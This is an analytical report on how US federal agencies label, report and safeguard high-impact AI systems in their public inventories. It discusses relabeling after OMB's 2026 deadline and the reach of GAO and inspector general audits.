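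Fraud detection in government services is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The managers could argue that a flag only starts an inquiry and that an investigator decides what happens next, which would be a reasonable argument under Kupor's reading if investigators examined each loan afresh. But the inspector general found that the SBA had no working process for identifying high-impact uses, so the managers had no established procedure to support their answer.

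The stakes for borrowers could be high. When it expanded the work in July, SBA (2026) said Palantir's software would help it support criminal enforcement and recover stolen funds. The agency has suspended more than 150,000 borrowers over suspected pandemic fraud, according to *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026), but the Palantir tool did not necessarily flag them.

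The missing entry is harder to judge. Agencies had to send their inventories to OMB by December 22, 2025, before the SBA signed the deal, and OMB encourages but does not require updates between annual reports. But agencies must list systems they are still acquiring, and the SBA did not publish its inventory until March.

Even if the inspector general is right about the label, the SBA might not have to apply the safeguards yet because of the exemption for pilots. The July expansion makes that exemption harder to justify. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

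### Changing the stage instead of the label

An agency can also avoid the nine safeguard questions for a deployed system without changing its label, by moving it back to an earlier stage or retiring it.

These moves affect people differently. The agency is still developing or buying a "pre-deployment" system, so nobody should be relying on it for real work. A retired system should be switched off. The agency lists it as retired in one more inventory and can then leave it out. But a system that goes back to a pilot can remain in use, and unless the agency reduces the system's scale, the same officers can use it on the same people with fewer safeguards.

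### What agencies changed in 2026

Several agencies revised their inventories around the April 3, 2026 deadline. The Energy Department had two deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and relabeled both as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The agency told FedScoop that it was still confirming the status of its AI uses and described this as routine verification.

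Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact systems back to pre-deployment or retired them, and kept 90 in deployment. The State Department retired a high-impact pilot, although its spokesperson said it had not decommissioned any AI. NASA said it had removed uses that failed to meet the requirements, and Labor said it had paused or discontinued any such uses. Labor also assigned risk labels for the first time and marked one use, a tool that removes personal information, as high-impact.

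DHS did not publish its revision until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version and found these changes:

| System | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (border agency) | High-impact | Presumed high-impact but determined not |
| Consular Consolidated Database (immigration benefits agency) | High-impact | Presumed high-impact but determined not |
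| Answer Engine (airport security agency) | Not labeled high-impact | High-impact |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Deployed | Pilot |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | Pre-deployment | Deployed |
| Hurricane Score (ICE) | High-impact | Retired |
| Résumé screening tool (ICE) | High-impact | Retired |
| FLIR 280 HD, which detects people in distress in water (Coast Guard) | High-impact pilot | Retired |
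| Source code tool (border agency) | Pre-deployment, not high-impact | Retired |
| AskTSA, which helps staff handle customer queries (airport security agency) | Deployed | Entry deleted |

DHS explained only one of the two downgrades. It said the consular database works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision. It gave no reason for downgrading the traveler identity tool, and it deleted the safeguard answers it had published for that tool in January. It also deleted the answers for the license plate tool, all of which had read "in-progress".

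The correction for the translation tool went in the other direction, but it came late. DHS now gives the tool's start date as June 2025, seven months before it published an inventory that listed the tool as pre-deployment. OMB's form uses the same date field for pilots and full deployments, so the June date may mark the start of a trial at ICE. Even then, "pre-deployment" would have been the wrong stage, and a wrong stage, like a wrong label, can let an agency skip the safeguard questions.

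### Telling corrections from evasion

Some of these changes have a plausible innocent explanation. Oak Ridge may have been too cautious when it first labeled Copilot, a general office assistant, as high-impact. The rules also require agencies to retire a system that can't meet the safeguards. ICE's résumé tool might be an example, since in January the agency was already using it but still working on its pre-deployment tests. The Hurricane Score fits that explanation less well, because Hysen had found in 2024 that it complied with the older, broader safeguards. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended.

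The license plate tool looks more like evasion. DHS had listed it as deployed, with a start date of September 2025, and had not completed any of the tool's safeguards by January. After the deadline, DHS listed it as a pilot. ICE may have scaled the tool back, but it has not publicly explained the change.

The traveler identity tool's new label is harder to explain. The border agency had already filled in the safeguard answers, so avoiding that paperwork is an unlikely motive. But the new label does free the agency from the continuing duties, such as monitoring and appeals.

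FedScoop named five downgrades across the government and only one upgrade. This imbalance is weaker evidence of evasion than it seems, because agencies preparing for the deadline had good reason to recheck the systems they had already marked high-impact, and correcting mistakes on that list can only produce downgrades. It would be more suspicious if an agency had also rechecked its lower-risk entries and still found only downgrades to make.

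Knowing which systems agencies downgraded would help distinguish corrections from attempts to avoid the safeguards. If an agency had 40 high-impact systems in January, half of them with complete safeguards, two downgrades from each half would look like ordinary corrections. Eight downgrades from the incomplete half and none from the other would suggest that the agency was relabeling systems it could not bring into compliance. That pattern would not prove it, because staff who thought a label was wrong might not have bothered to finish the safeguards. Anyone with copies of the January and July inventories could attempt this comparison for DHS, though the numbers would be small.

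A better test of an individual label is whether the AI changes decisions. The Farm Relief Agency could hide Claim Screener's scores from caseworkers for a random half of the claims. Suppose that, among claims with high fraud scores, caseworkers refuse 60% when they see the score and 20% when they don't. The score then accounts for about two-thirds of the refusals in the first group, so it would be hard to deny that the score is a principal basis for them. If the figures were 22% and 20%, the agency would have good evidence for a downgrade. The overrule rate is easier to collect but harder to interpret, since a low rate could mean either that the AI is usually right or that caseworkers don't check it.

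Changes of stage are easier to check. ICE could publish the number of users and searches the license plate tool had before and after it became a pilot, the chief AI officer's certification, and the date the pilot will end. An auditor could check whether officers can still open the Hurricane Score, whether ICE is still paying for it, and whether another system now ranks the same people.

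## What agencies say about their safeguards

An agency that keeps a system marked as deployed and high-impact must answer nine questions about its safeguards, mostly by choosing from a menu. Even true answers can give the public very little information. Suppose the fictional Farm Relief Agency tests its fraud detector, Claim Screener, on 50 old claims and finds that it flags honest farmers as often as dishonest ones. If the agency puts the system into use anyway, it can still truthfully answer "yes" to the question about whether it tested the system before deployment.

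### The nine questions

OMB's guidance for 2025 gives each question's wording and field type, but not the menu options. Some of the options appear in agencies' published entries and on *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent website that tallies the answers in OMB's combined file.

| Subject of the question | Answers in published entries, in short | What a "yes" commits the agency to |
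|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Yes; in progress | Some test took place |
| Impact assessment | Yes; in progress | The agency finished the assessment |
| Potential impacts | The agency's own words | No "yes" is possible; the agency describes the impacts and how it identified them |
| Independent review | Review by the chief AI officer; in progress; waived | A reviewer examined the use case |
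| Monitoring | Protocols established; protocols in development | A process for detecting harm exists |
| Operator training | Yes; in progress | Training is "sufficient and periodic" |
| Fail-safe | Yes; in progress; not applicable | An "appropriate" fail-safe exists |
| Appeals | Established; in progress; not applicable; precluded by law | Affected people have a way to contest the outcome |
| Feedback from users and the public | Steps selected from a list; in progress | The agency took the steps it selected |

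Agencies do not have to support any of these answers with evidence. OMB could easily have asked for some, since the same form has fields for links to a system's privacy assessment and source code when those are public. It has no field for a link to the AI impact assessment.

An agency can also answer "yes" to the questions about monitoring and appeals once a process exists, even if no one has monitored anything or decided an appeal. The guidance does not define "sufficient" training or an "appropriate" fail-safe, so agencies judge these for themselves.

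Even an "independent" reviewer can work for the same agency. Vought makes the chief AI officer responsible for setting up the review process, and the website's tally includes the answer "CAIO Review", apparently to this question. So the official who must promote AI across the agency may also review it. Internal review can still find faults, as Homeland Security's did with the Hurricane Score, and an agency's own staff have access to the system that an outsider would struggle to get.

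### What agencies reported by the deadline

In April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the April 3 deadline for putting the safeguards in place. Veterans Affairs, which had the most to report, said it had complied. It filled in all nine fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams.

NASA also said that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails. But its updated inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in development and the independent review as incomplete. The two statements can't both have been current. Asking about each safeguard separately lets readers spot conflicts like this without an audit.

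Other agencies' answers were harder to interpret or openly incomplete:

- The Labor Department said it had implemented every practice for its single high-impact use.
- The State Department had met some of the requirements for its two remaining high-impact uses, but gave no information about an appeal process for either.
- The Environmental Protection Agency had one deployed high-impact use left, and it did not yet meet all the requirements.
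- The General Services Administration said it had not had to shut anything down for non-compliance. Its inventory didn't sort uses by risk, so readers could not tell which systems needed the safeguards.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory. Justice and Homeland Security matter most because they account for 169 of the government's 445 high-impact uses, or 38%. Earlier in the year, the trade publication MeriTalk reported that the FBI, which is part of Justice, had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses. Other parts of Justice were in a similar position.

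The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had a partial excuse, since a government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept it, because the department had known the deadline for a year. Agencies had known about most of the safeguards since March 2024. Under the 2024 rules, OMB could grant extensions lasting until December 1, 2025 at the latest. Vought's deadline gave every agency another four months.

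### Waivers

Very few agencies seem to have used waivers to excuse missing safeguards. FedScoop found that most inventories did not mention waivers. The waiver at Los Alamos National Laboratory covered only the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned.

NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency both listed unfinished safeguards after the deadline, and FedScoop mentioned no waiver for either, so the small number of waivers doesn't show that agencies have finished their safeguards. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach.

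Even if an agency withholds a system from its inventory, it must publish how many such systems have a waiver under OMB's rules and how many requirements it has waived for each.

DHS has since created a separate waiver power that may leave less of a record. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that a directive in force since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so on its face it can't override OMB's minimum practices, but it can lift the department's own additional rules. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the directive doesn't require waivers to have independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiration date.

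### How many safeguards agencies claim

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* last rebuilt its tally from OMB's file on August 20, 2026. It covers eight of the nine questions, leaving out the free-text description of impacts. For the 445 high-impact entries, the answers were:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
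| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeals | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Feedback | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |

The website's figures count entries, not agencies, so its statement that roughly seven in ten agencies "have said nothing at all" is a misreading. Many of the blank entries did not need an answer because the system was not fully deployed. Veterans Affairs alone had 215 high-impact uses but only 90 in deployment by April, which would explain about 125 of the blanks. Other blanks may be real omissions, but the tally does not separate them from those that needed no answer.

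The figures probably also predate some of the April updates, even though the website compiled them in August. If Veterans Affairs had answered "yes" on testing for most of its 90 systems, the total would be well above 45. Either OMB's file contains the department's older entries, or the department answered "in progress" for many systems, which would be hard to reconcile with its statement that it had complied. The first explanation seems more likely, so the table is better evidence about the months before the deadline than about the period since.

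Where agencies did answer, "in progress" was about twice as common as "established" for most safeguards. Appeals were the weakest safeguard, with an established process for only 16 of the 128 entries that had an answer. Agencies said appeals did not apply to another 34. Sometimes a law rules appeals out, but the answer can be contentious. DHS said appeals did not apply to Answer Engine, an airport screening tool, but Bowman told FedScoop that the tool could contribute to someone being detained or prevented from traveling.

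### Mobile Fortify

An ICE officer using the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify photographs a person's face or identity document, or captures contactless fingerprints. The app sends the data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems search for matches and return them with biographical information.

ICE began using the app on May 20, 2025. Eight months later, the January 2026 version of DHS's inventory listed every safeguard for it as still in progress. Under potential impacts, ICE wrote only that it would identify them during the impact assessment.

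In a copy of the entry, the answer about operator training does not fit the question. It repeats the answer about monitoring, that the "development of monitoring protocols" is in progress. ICE could have made the mistake, or it could have come from the menu or the copying.

DHS later changed the entry's answer on monitoring to "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), which noted that the entry gave no monitoring results or performance rate. The new answer fills the field properly, but it would be much more useful if it also included the number of searches officers had run, how often the app had returned the wrong person, and what had happened to the people it misidentified.

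ICE's entry also does not make clear who tested the app as officers use it. ICE says that it did not train, test or evaluate the matching models, and refers readers to CBP's entry. A test by CBP could show how well the models match good photographs without showing how well they match pictures taken on a phone in the street. Each agency could therefore report honestly on its own part even if no one had tested the app under the conditions in which officers use it.

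Bowman praised a different ICE entry, for a real-time translation service, as "what a good disclosure looks like". It names the vendor and describes the risks and the steps ICE takes to reduce them. This gives outsiders something to check. If ICE says that an interpreter corrects translation errors, for example, an auditor can ask how often. But a description of risks and precautions is not a measurement of them. The entry also got a more basic fact wrong, listing the service as pre-deployment for months after its reported start date.

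*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, Just Security, October 21, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes, the analysis describes the entries as too thin for the public to judge how risky a system is or how it affects people. DHS could reply that GAO found the required information in DHS's January inventory. Both points can be correct, because OMB does not require agencies to publish results. The lack of detail is therefore partly OMB's fault, but DHS is responsible for missing the deadline and for not explaining some of its changes.

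### Plans to comply

Agencies also describe their safeguards in published compliance plans, which explain how they will follow OMB's AI memorandum. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) examined these plans in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, written for Stanford University and the Administrative Conference of the United States. By October 20, 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) had published a plan or a written statement that they did not use AI. Only 5 of 40 agencies (12%) had published the AI plans required by a 2019 executive order.

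That is a big improvement, although the comparison somewhat overstates it because the 86% covers only large agencies. Wang and colleagues also found that fewer plans answered the more specific questions. Of the 42 agencies with plans, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI and 32 said what that body should achieve, but only 14 explained how it would do so. On generative AI, 25 agencies reported having internal guidance, 14 said they had set up safeguards, and 9 (21%) explained how the safeguards worked.

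Even a detailed plan is weak evidence of practice. Agencies had to publish these plans by September 24, 2024, more than two months before the safeguards were due, so the plans mostly described intentions. OMB had also given agencies a template, and Wang and colleagues could reconstruct much of it from phrases that many plans shared. Agencies could therefore copy suitable wording long before they had built any safeguards.

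Agencies also need staff and money to carry out their intentions. Of the 80 chief AI officers whom agencies publicly named, 71 also held another senior post. About two-thirds of agencies did not specifically request AI funding in their budget justifications for 2025, and the Commerce Department called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement.

The later record suggests that having a plan did little to indicate whether an agency would report on time. All 24 agencies with a statutory chief financial officer had published a plan by October 2024, including the five departments that posted no updated inventory in time for FedScoop's inquiry in April 2026.

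### How informative a "yes" is

A "yes" on the form is good evidence of a safeguard only if agencies without the safeguard would usually answer something else. A simple ratio captures this:

informativeness of a "yes" = chance of "yes" when the safeguard exists ÷ chance of "yes" when it does not

If the ratio is 1, agencies are equally likely to say "yes" either way, so the answer provides no evidence. The higher the ratio, the more a "yes" should raise a reader's confidence.

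Suppose that 80 of 100 systems have been properly tested, and that agencies answer "yes" for all 80 and for 14 (70%) of the 20 untested systems. The ratio of the two rates is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. Of the 94 "yes" answers, 80 are true, so a reader who sees a "yes" can be about 85% confident that the system was tested, compared with 80% before reading the form. For a "yes" to raise confidence from 80% to 95%, agencies could give that answer for no more than about 21% of untested systems, a ratio of at least 4.75.

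The share of "yes" answers that are true also depends on how common the safeguard is. If only 30 of the 100 systems had been tested and agencies answered in the same way, they would give 79 "yes" answers, and only 38% of those would be true.

An answer of "in progress" is usually more believable than a "yes", because an agency has little to gain by falsely reporting that it hasn't finished. In the first example, all six systems without a "yes" really are untested.

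The 70% in the example is invented, and nobody has measured the real rate. But the tally of OMB's file puts an upper limit on it for the period it covers. In that file, 45 entries reported testing as established and 82 as in progress. Even if all 45 claims were false, agencies would have claimed a test for only 45 of 127 untested systems, or 35%, so they were more candid than the agencies in the example.

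Before April 3, 2026, though, an agency could report a safeguard as "in progress" and keep using the system. After that date, the same answer for a deployed high-impact system meant that the agency should have stopped using it or obtained a waiver. Staff therefore had a new reason to choose "yes", whether or not they had finished the work. Agencies also had more time to finish it, so more systems may now have the safeguards even if each "yes" is less informative.

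The answer on monitoring for Mobile Fortify changed from "in progress" to "yes" after the deadline. ICE may have completed the protocols. To find out, someone would have to read the protocols and check what ICE has recorded since it began using them.

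## How GAO and inspectors general check the reports

GAO and the inspectors general can ask an agency for the test results and monitoring protocols behind a "yes" on the inventory form, which the public usually can't do. But most of their published AI audits compare agencies' paperwork with the rules, and even the more thorough ones rely heavily on what agencies tell them.

### How an audit works

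Auditors first decide which agencies to examine and what question to answer. They then choose the laws, guidance or good practices they will judge the agency against. GAO's auditors collect documents, interview officials and check the agency's data for obvious errors, such as blank fields and duplicates. They send the agency a draft, publish its comments and recommend changes. They track each recommendation until the agency shows that it has acted. Inspectors general follow much the same steps inside a single agency.

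Agencies' comments sometimes correct the auditors. In 2023, Veterans Affairs objected that the guidance allowed it to list certain health research, and GAO changed its report. But GAO kept its recommendation because the department had still entered development stages that the form didn't allow. The department also said it had already improved its inventory but sent no evidence.

What an auditor can learn depends on how deep the audit goes. The owner of Claim Screener, the fictional fraud detector, answered "yes" to the question about testing. An auditor could confirm in a minute that the field has an answer. By reading the test report, the auditor might learn that the tool flagged honest farmers as often as dishonest ones. The auditor would have to follow real appeals through the office to find out whether farmers' appeals work.

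A desk review is an audit that compares documents with rules without examining the systems. It can catch a blank answer or a contradiction, but it will probably miss a false answer if the paperwork is consistent.

GAO's AI Accountability Framework, published in June 2021, is a guide for more detailed audits. It groups good practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring, and lists questions for auditors to ask and types of evidence to collect for each practice. For example, auditors ask how the agency recorded where its data came from and whether the data are accurate and complete. GAO developed the framework from a forum of 23 experts and other sources.

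### The audit of 23 agencies

GAO's broadest check of the inventories ran from April 2022 to December 2023. GAO compared the lists that 23 large civilian agencies had sent to OMB with the official instructions for compiling them. Twenty of the agencies listed a total of 1,241 AI use cases. The other three, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration, reported none.

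Agencies cleared 888 of the use cases for publication. GAO treated the other 353 as undisclosed, but agencies didn't necessarily decide to withhold them all. GAO also counted a use case as undisclosed if the agency left the question about publication blank.

Only five agencies gave all the required information for every use case: the Justice and Education departments, the Social Security Administration, the government's personnel office and the National Science Foundation. In the other 15 inventories GAO found these problems:

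- Thirteen agencies left out required information, such as the office responsible or the stage of development. Across all the inventories, the stage was missing for 346 use cases.
- Nine agencies entered a stage that was not among the permitted choices, which affected 151 use cases. Veterans Affairs wrote "FDA approved" for one.
- Nine agencies listed research and development that the rules excluded, 277 use cases in all, or 22% of the total.
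- Four agencies had duplicate entries.
- Homeland Security and State listed systems that they later decided were not AI. State removed 15 of them.

The agencies blamed staff mistakes and differing interpretations of the instructions. Veterans Affairs said that the permitted stages didn't fit its systems and that the form had no "other" option. State had listed research projects because it expected them to go into use.

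These explanations are believable, since most of the errors did not make the agencies look better. Several errors made the lists too long. The total of 1,241 is therefore hard to interpret, because an agency could pad its list with research while leaving out systems already in use.

GAO's audit could catch padding in agencies' reports but was poorly suited to finding omissions. For example, GAO recorded that the SBA had no AI and made no recommendation to it. The SBA told GAO in November 2023 that the report was accurate, six months after announcing on its website that it used AI to vet loan applications. ExecutiveGov reported that Senator Joni Ernst questioned the agency about such omissions in 2024. A later GAO audit of the agency documented them two years after that.

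NASA, which had the longest list, with 390 use cases, told GAO that it relies on its AI practitioners to "report faithfully on their activities". GAO faulted NASA for including research, which may help explain why the list had shrunk to 18 entries by 2024.

Fifteen of GAO's 35 recommendations were for an agency to fix its inventory. The rest concerned other duties, such as OMB's overdue guidance on using AI and agencies' plans to make their systems comply with the 2020 executive order. Ten agencies agreed, three agreed in part and four took no position. OMB and the White House science office each disagreed with one recommendation.

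### What became of the recommendations

By July 2025, 19 months after the audit, agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations, according to GAO. None of the four was about an inventory. GAO's tracking page shows that two concerned programs for rotating federal staff between jobs, and one concerned the Transportation Department's plans for regulating AI. GAO closed the fourth because President Biden's 2023 executive order contained the policy schedule GAO had asked OMB to publish. President Trump has since rescinded that order.

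Progress has been slow partly because GAO requires evidence, which OMB's form doesn't. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but didn't supply a copy, so GAO left the recommendation open. Homeland Security sent its 2023 inventory, but GAO found it still had gaps. Transportation had compiled its new list using the previous year's instructions. Other agencies were waiting for OMB to finish its next rules.

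GAO testified to Congress that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of the government's high-impact AI uses, still had not resolved GAO's concerns about its AI inventory in September 2025.

Homeland Security did better. In February 2026, GAO found that the inventory the department had published in January contained the required information, EconoTimes reported. This was progress, since GAO had rejected the 2023 version. The finding is good evidence that the department filled in the form, but not necessarily that its answers were accurate.

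GAO's finding is much weaker evidence that the answers were true. For example, the same inventory gave the wrong stage for the translation service at Immigration and Customs Enforcement. An entry can also contain everything the form requires even if none of its safeguards is finished, because "in progress" counts as an answer. Checking the listed entries can't reveal a system that the department left off. GAO's finding also predates the July revision, in which the department deleted its safeguard answers for two tools.

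GAO can't order an agency to act, but its recommendations have considerable influence over time. By January 2026, agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier, according to Legis1. After GAO's 2021 facial recognition audit, 10 of 13 agencies had begun tracking their employees' use of outside systems by November 2023. Because agencies can take years to implement recommendations, it would be unfair to compare the 11% implemented by July 2025 with the usual five-year rate.

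But five years is a long time to wait for a correct inventory, because an agency may have replaced many of the listed systems by then. The rules have also changed twice since 2023. Homeland Security had 507 open GAO recommendations of all kinds in July 2026. GAO had marked 39 recommendations to the department as priorities in May 2025, and the department implemented five of those over the next 14 months.

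### A closer look at two systems

In a separate audit published in February 2024, GAO set out to examine the two cybersecurity uses listed in Homeland Security's 2022 AI inventory. Both belonged to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which shares information about cyber threats with companies and other governments. One tool scores how much confidence to place in the information participants submit. The other flags personal details in those submissions so that an analyst can remove any unrelated to the threat.

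After months of interviews and document requests, CISA staff told GAO that the scoring tool wasn't AI, but the headquarters office that compiled the inventory had listed it because it met the executive order's broad definition of AI. The department described the tool as a predictive model. It was still on the public list in November 2023.

GAO concluded that one of the two entries was wrong. This depends on accepting CISA's view over headquarters' view, and GAO reports no technical test that settled the matter. But the disagreement exposed a clear weakness in how the department built its list, because headquarters had no step for confirming that a submission was AI. It relied on the component agencies, some of which never replied when it asked them to revise their entries. CISA staff didn't know how to get a system removed from the list.

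The audit also gives a rare view of what happened before publication. Components submitted 79 use cases for the 2022 inventory, and headquarters published 21, about a quarter of them. It left out uses that a component had marked as sensitive and those that were purely research, as the rules allowed. Someone who saw only the public list would not have known that most of the submissions were missing.

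GAO then judged the remaining tool against 11 practices from its framework. CISA had fully implemented four, partly implemented five, and not implemented two, both about data. Officials could not document what data the developers had used to build the tool, because the staff involved had left and the agency kept records for only three years. They thought the data might have included invented names, email addresses and Social Security numbers, and still considered it adequate. CISA measured the tool's accuracy but not its speed, although sharing threat information quickly was one of its main goals.

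An inventory entry probably wouldn't reveal any of this. GAO read specifications, workflows and test plans and interviewed the people in charge, but it didn't measure how often the tool missed personal details. This was still a desk review, though far more detailed than the audit of 23 agencies.

The department accepted all eight recommendations, and GAO had closed them all as implemented by January 2025. Some of the changes were substantial. For example, CISA now tracks the number of detections, the rate of false detections and how long it takes to pass information on, and its analysts review the figures every month.

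Other fixes are harder to assess. GAO closed the recommendation about the origins of the data based on a document describing how outside partners submit threat information to CISA. The document is useful but doesn't appear to establish what data the original developers used. GAO closed the recommendation about the inventory based on October 2024 guidance that makes one manager in each component responsible for accuracy and has a headquarters official review the submissions.

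### What Homeland Security's inspector general found

Three months after the department issued that guidance, its inspector general reported that the department had no formal process for identifying, reviewing and validating the AI data that components submitted, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The two offices may have been looking at different periods, since auditors often finish gathering evidence months before they publish. Or the components may not yet have put the guidance into practice.

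Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reported that the DHS inspector general gave the department credit for appointing a chief AI officer, taking inventories and setting up working groups. But the auditors found little evidence that the department was complying with privacy and civil liberties requirements.

They also found late entries, as well as use cases that the department had left out of its public inventory without a formal justification. The inspector general counted 66 such omissions.

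The rules let the department withhold some uses, so many of the 66 omissions may have been lawful. But without a formal written justification for each, neither the auditors nor the department's own leaders could easily tell whether a system had been withheld because it was sensitive or had just been forgotten.

The department's approval process for commercial generative AI had a similar weakness. According to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*, officials relied on vendors' assessments of their own products and did little validation themselves. If the department uses those assessments in an inventory entry, its self-report is based on the vendors' self-reports.

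The inspector general made 20 recommendations, and the department accepted them all, ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use* reported.

Inspectors general don't always go this far. The Interior Department inspector general's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Development* (July 2025) gives background on AI and an overview of the department's AI uses and policies. Such an overview can help an audit office plan later work, but it is of little use for checking an inventory.

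An inspector general's main advantage is closeness to the agency. The SBA's inspector general objected to the missing Palantir entry eight months after the agency signed the deal, while the work was still expanding.

### Searching for missing systems at the tax agency

GAO's March 2026 audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is its best test of whether an inventory is complete. GAO obtained the agency's internal list, which had 126 active use cases in June 2025. Of these, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research. The auditors checked whether required fields were filled in and dates were consistent. They also searched other documents for AI missing from the list, then questioned the officials responsible.

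GAO found that the agency's internal list omitted several AI-enabled tools the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases. Sensitivity can't explain the omissions, because the list was supposed to include sensitive systems. GAO also found that more than a quarter of the entries lacked a description of how the AI would benefit the agency.

The agency was late to list many other systems. It reported 10 use cases in August 2022, when it first drew up an inventory. It had already begun work on 43 others that are still active, but didn't add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. Counting all 53 uses, the first list covered about 19%. Some of the 43 may have been exempt research, or may not have counted as AI under the rules at the time, so the agency probably listed a higher share of the uses it had to report.

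Later entries weren't always prompt either. In November 2022 the agency began work on a tool to spot users of its systems who might be insider threats, but it did not add the tool to the inventory until June 2025. Officials told GAO that the definition of what to include kept changing and that it took time to explain the requirements within the agency.

The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one for a proper quality check on inventory entries. It may struggle to find the staff to carry them out, since its research and analytics group told GAO it had lost 63 employees who worked full- or part-time on AI.

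GAO found omissions in its search that checking the listed entries could not have revealed. It did not try to estimate how many tools were still missing afterward.

### When agencies don't cooperate

Auditors can examine only the information they can get. GAO asked to meet officials at OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for its September 2025 report on federal AI requirements. Both offices declined, although the science office sent written comments. The refusals had little effect on that report because it listed 94 requirements without assessing whether agencies met them. A similar refusal would matter more in an audit of how OMB reviews the inventories, since OMB sees entries that the public doesn't.

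Although the two offices have refused some requests, GAO interviewed officials from both for its July 2025 report on generative AI. For that report, GAO chose 12 agencies that had publicly reported using generative AI and reviewed the inventories of the 11 that had to submit one. This selection excluded any agency that used generative AI but never reported it.

Homeland Security's inspector general has had more serious trouble. In a 2026 letter, the inspector general's office complained that the department's general counsel would not provide certain records unless auditors justified their requests under a test with "six distinct variables". It argued that the test has no basis in the law governing inspectors general. The general counsel had accused the office of seeking continuous, unlimited access to every information system in the department, which the office denied.

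If an agency selects the data extract that an auditor analyzes, the auditor is still relying on the agency's account. In one dispute, the Transportation Security Administration refused to give the inspector general access to Secure Flight, the database it uses to screen airline passengers. It eventually handed over extracts, but the inspector general could not confirm that they were genuine, according to AlterNet's *The letter that caused one Republican to lose it with Kristi Noem*. AlterNet is a partisan outlet, but the complaint it describes came from the inspector general.

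The department may also have pressured the inspector general's office. The department's general counsel warned the inspector general that Secretary Kristi Noem claimed the power to end his investigations, according to a letter from Senator Tammy Duckworth described in NBC News' *DHS warned its independent watchdog that Noem can kill its investigations* (2026). An inspector general who expects a secretary to use such a power may avoid the most sensitive subjects, even if the secretary never uses it.

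Presidents can remove inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including those at Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. Their offices stayed open, but the dismissals gave the remaining inspectors general reason to fear losing their jobs if they embarrassed the administration.

### How many systems auditors can examine

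Time is a more ordinary limit than obstruction. Three of GAO's audits of AI at civilian agencies each took well over a year:

| GAO audit | What it covered | Time taken | Closest look at a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Inventories of 23 agencies | 20 months | Comparison of entries with the instructions |
| February 2024 | Two cybersecurity uses | 17 months | Specifications and test plans for one tool |
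| March 2026 | The IRS inventory and AI management | 23 months | Documents and interviews, including on missing tools |

If GAO had ten teams and each took 17 months to examine one system, they would need about 63 years to examine the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory. The teams would speed up after the first few systems, and much of the 17 months went into work on the department's inventory process and writing the report. But agencies change their inventories every year, and no plausible increase in speed would let GAO examine every system this way.

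Testing a system would also take people who can evaluate models, and audit offices probably have few of them. GAO is trying to get more out of its staff by using AI. Its AI strategy, GAO (2026), describes work on tools that find patterns in data and automate routine tasks. The strategy also lists unauthorized AI use by GAO's own employees as a risk, so GAO faces the same problem as agencies whose managers don't know what AI their staff use.

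### The Defense Department, where there is no public list

The Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory, so auditors do more of the outside checking there. In October 2026, GAO reviewed how the department puts its principles for responsible AI into practice. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. That seems low for the largest department in the government, since NASA listed 425 for 2025. The department may count differently or group many tools into one use case, but outsiders have no list to check.

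GAO looked at selected use cases, including automatic target recognition, but its recommendations were about management. It recommended that the department's central AI office set clear roles and a meeting schedule for the forum that handles responsible AI issues, and address gaps in its workforce. The central office writes guidance, while the military services and defense agencies carry it out and assess their own maturity, so the central office also depends on self-reports.

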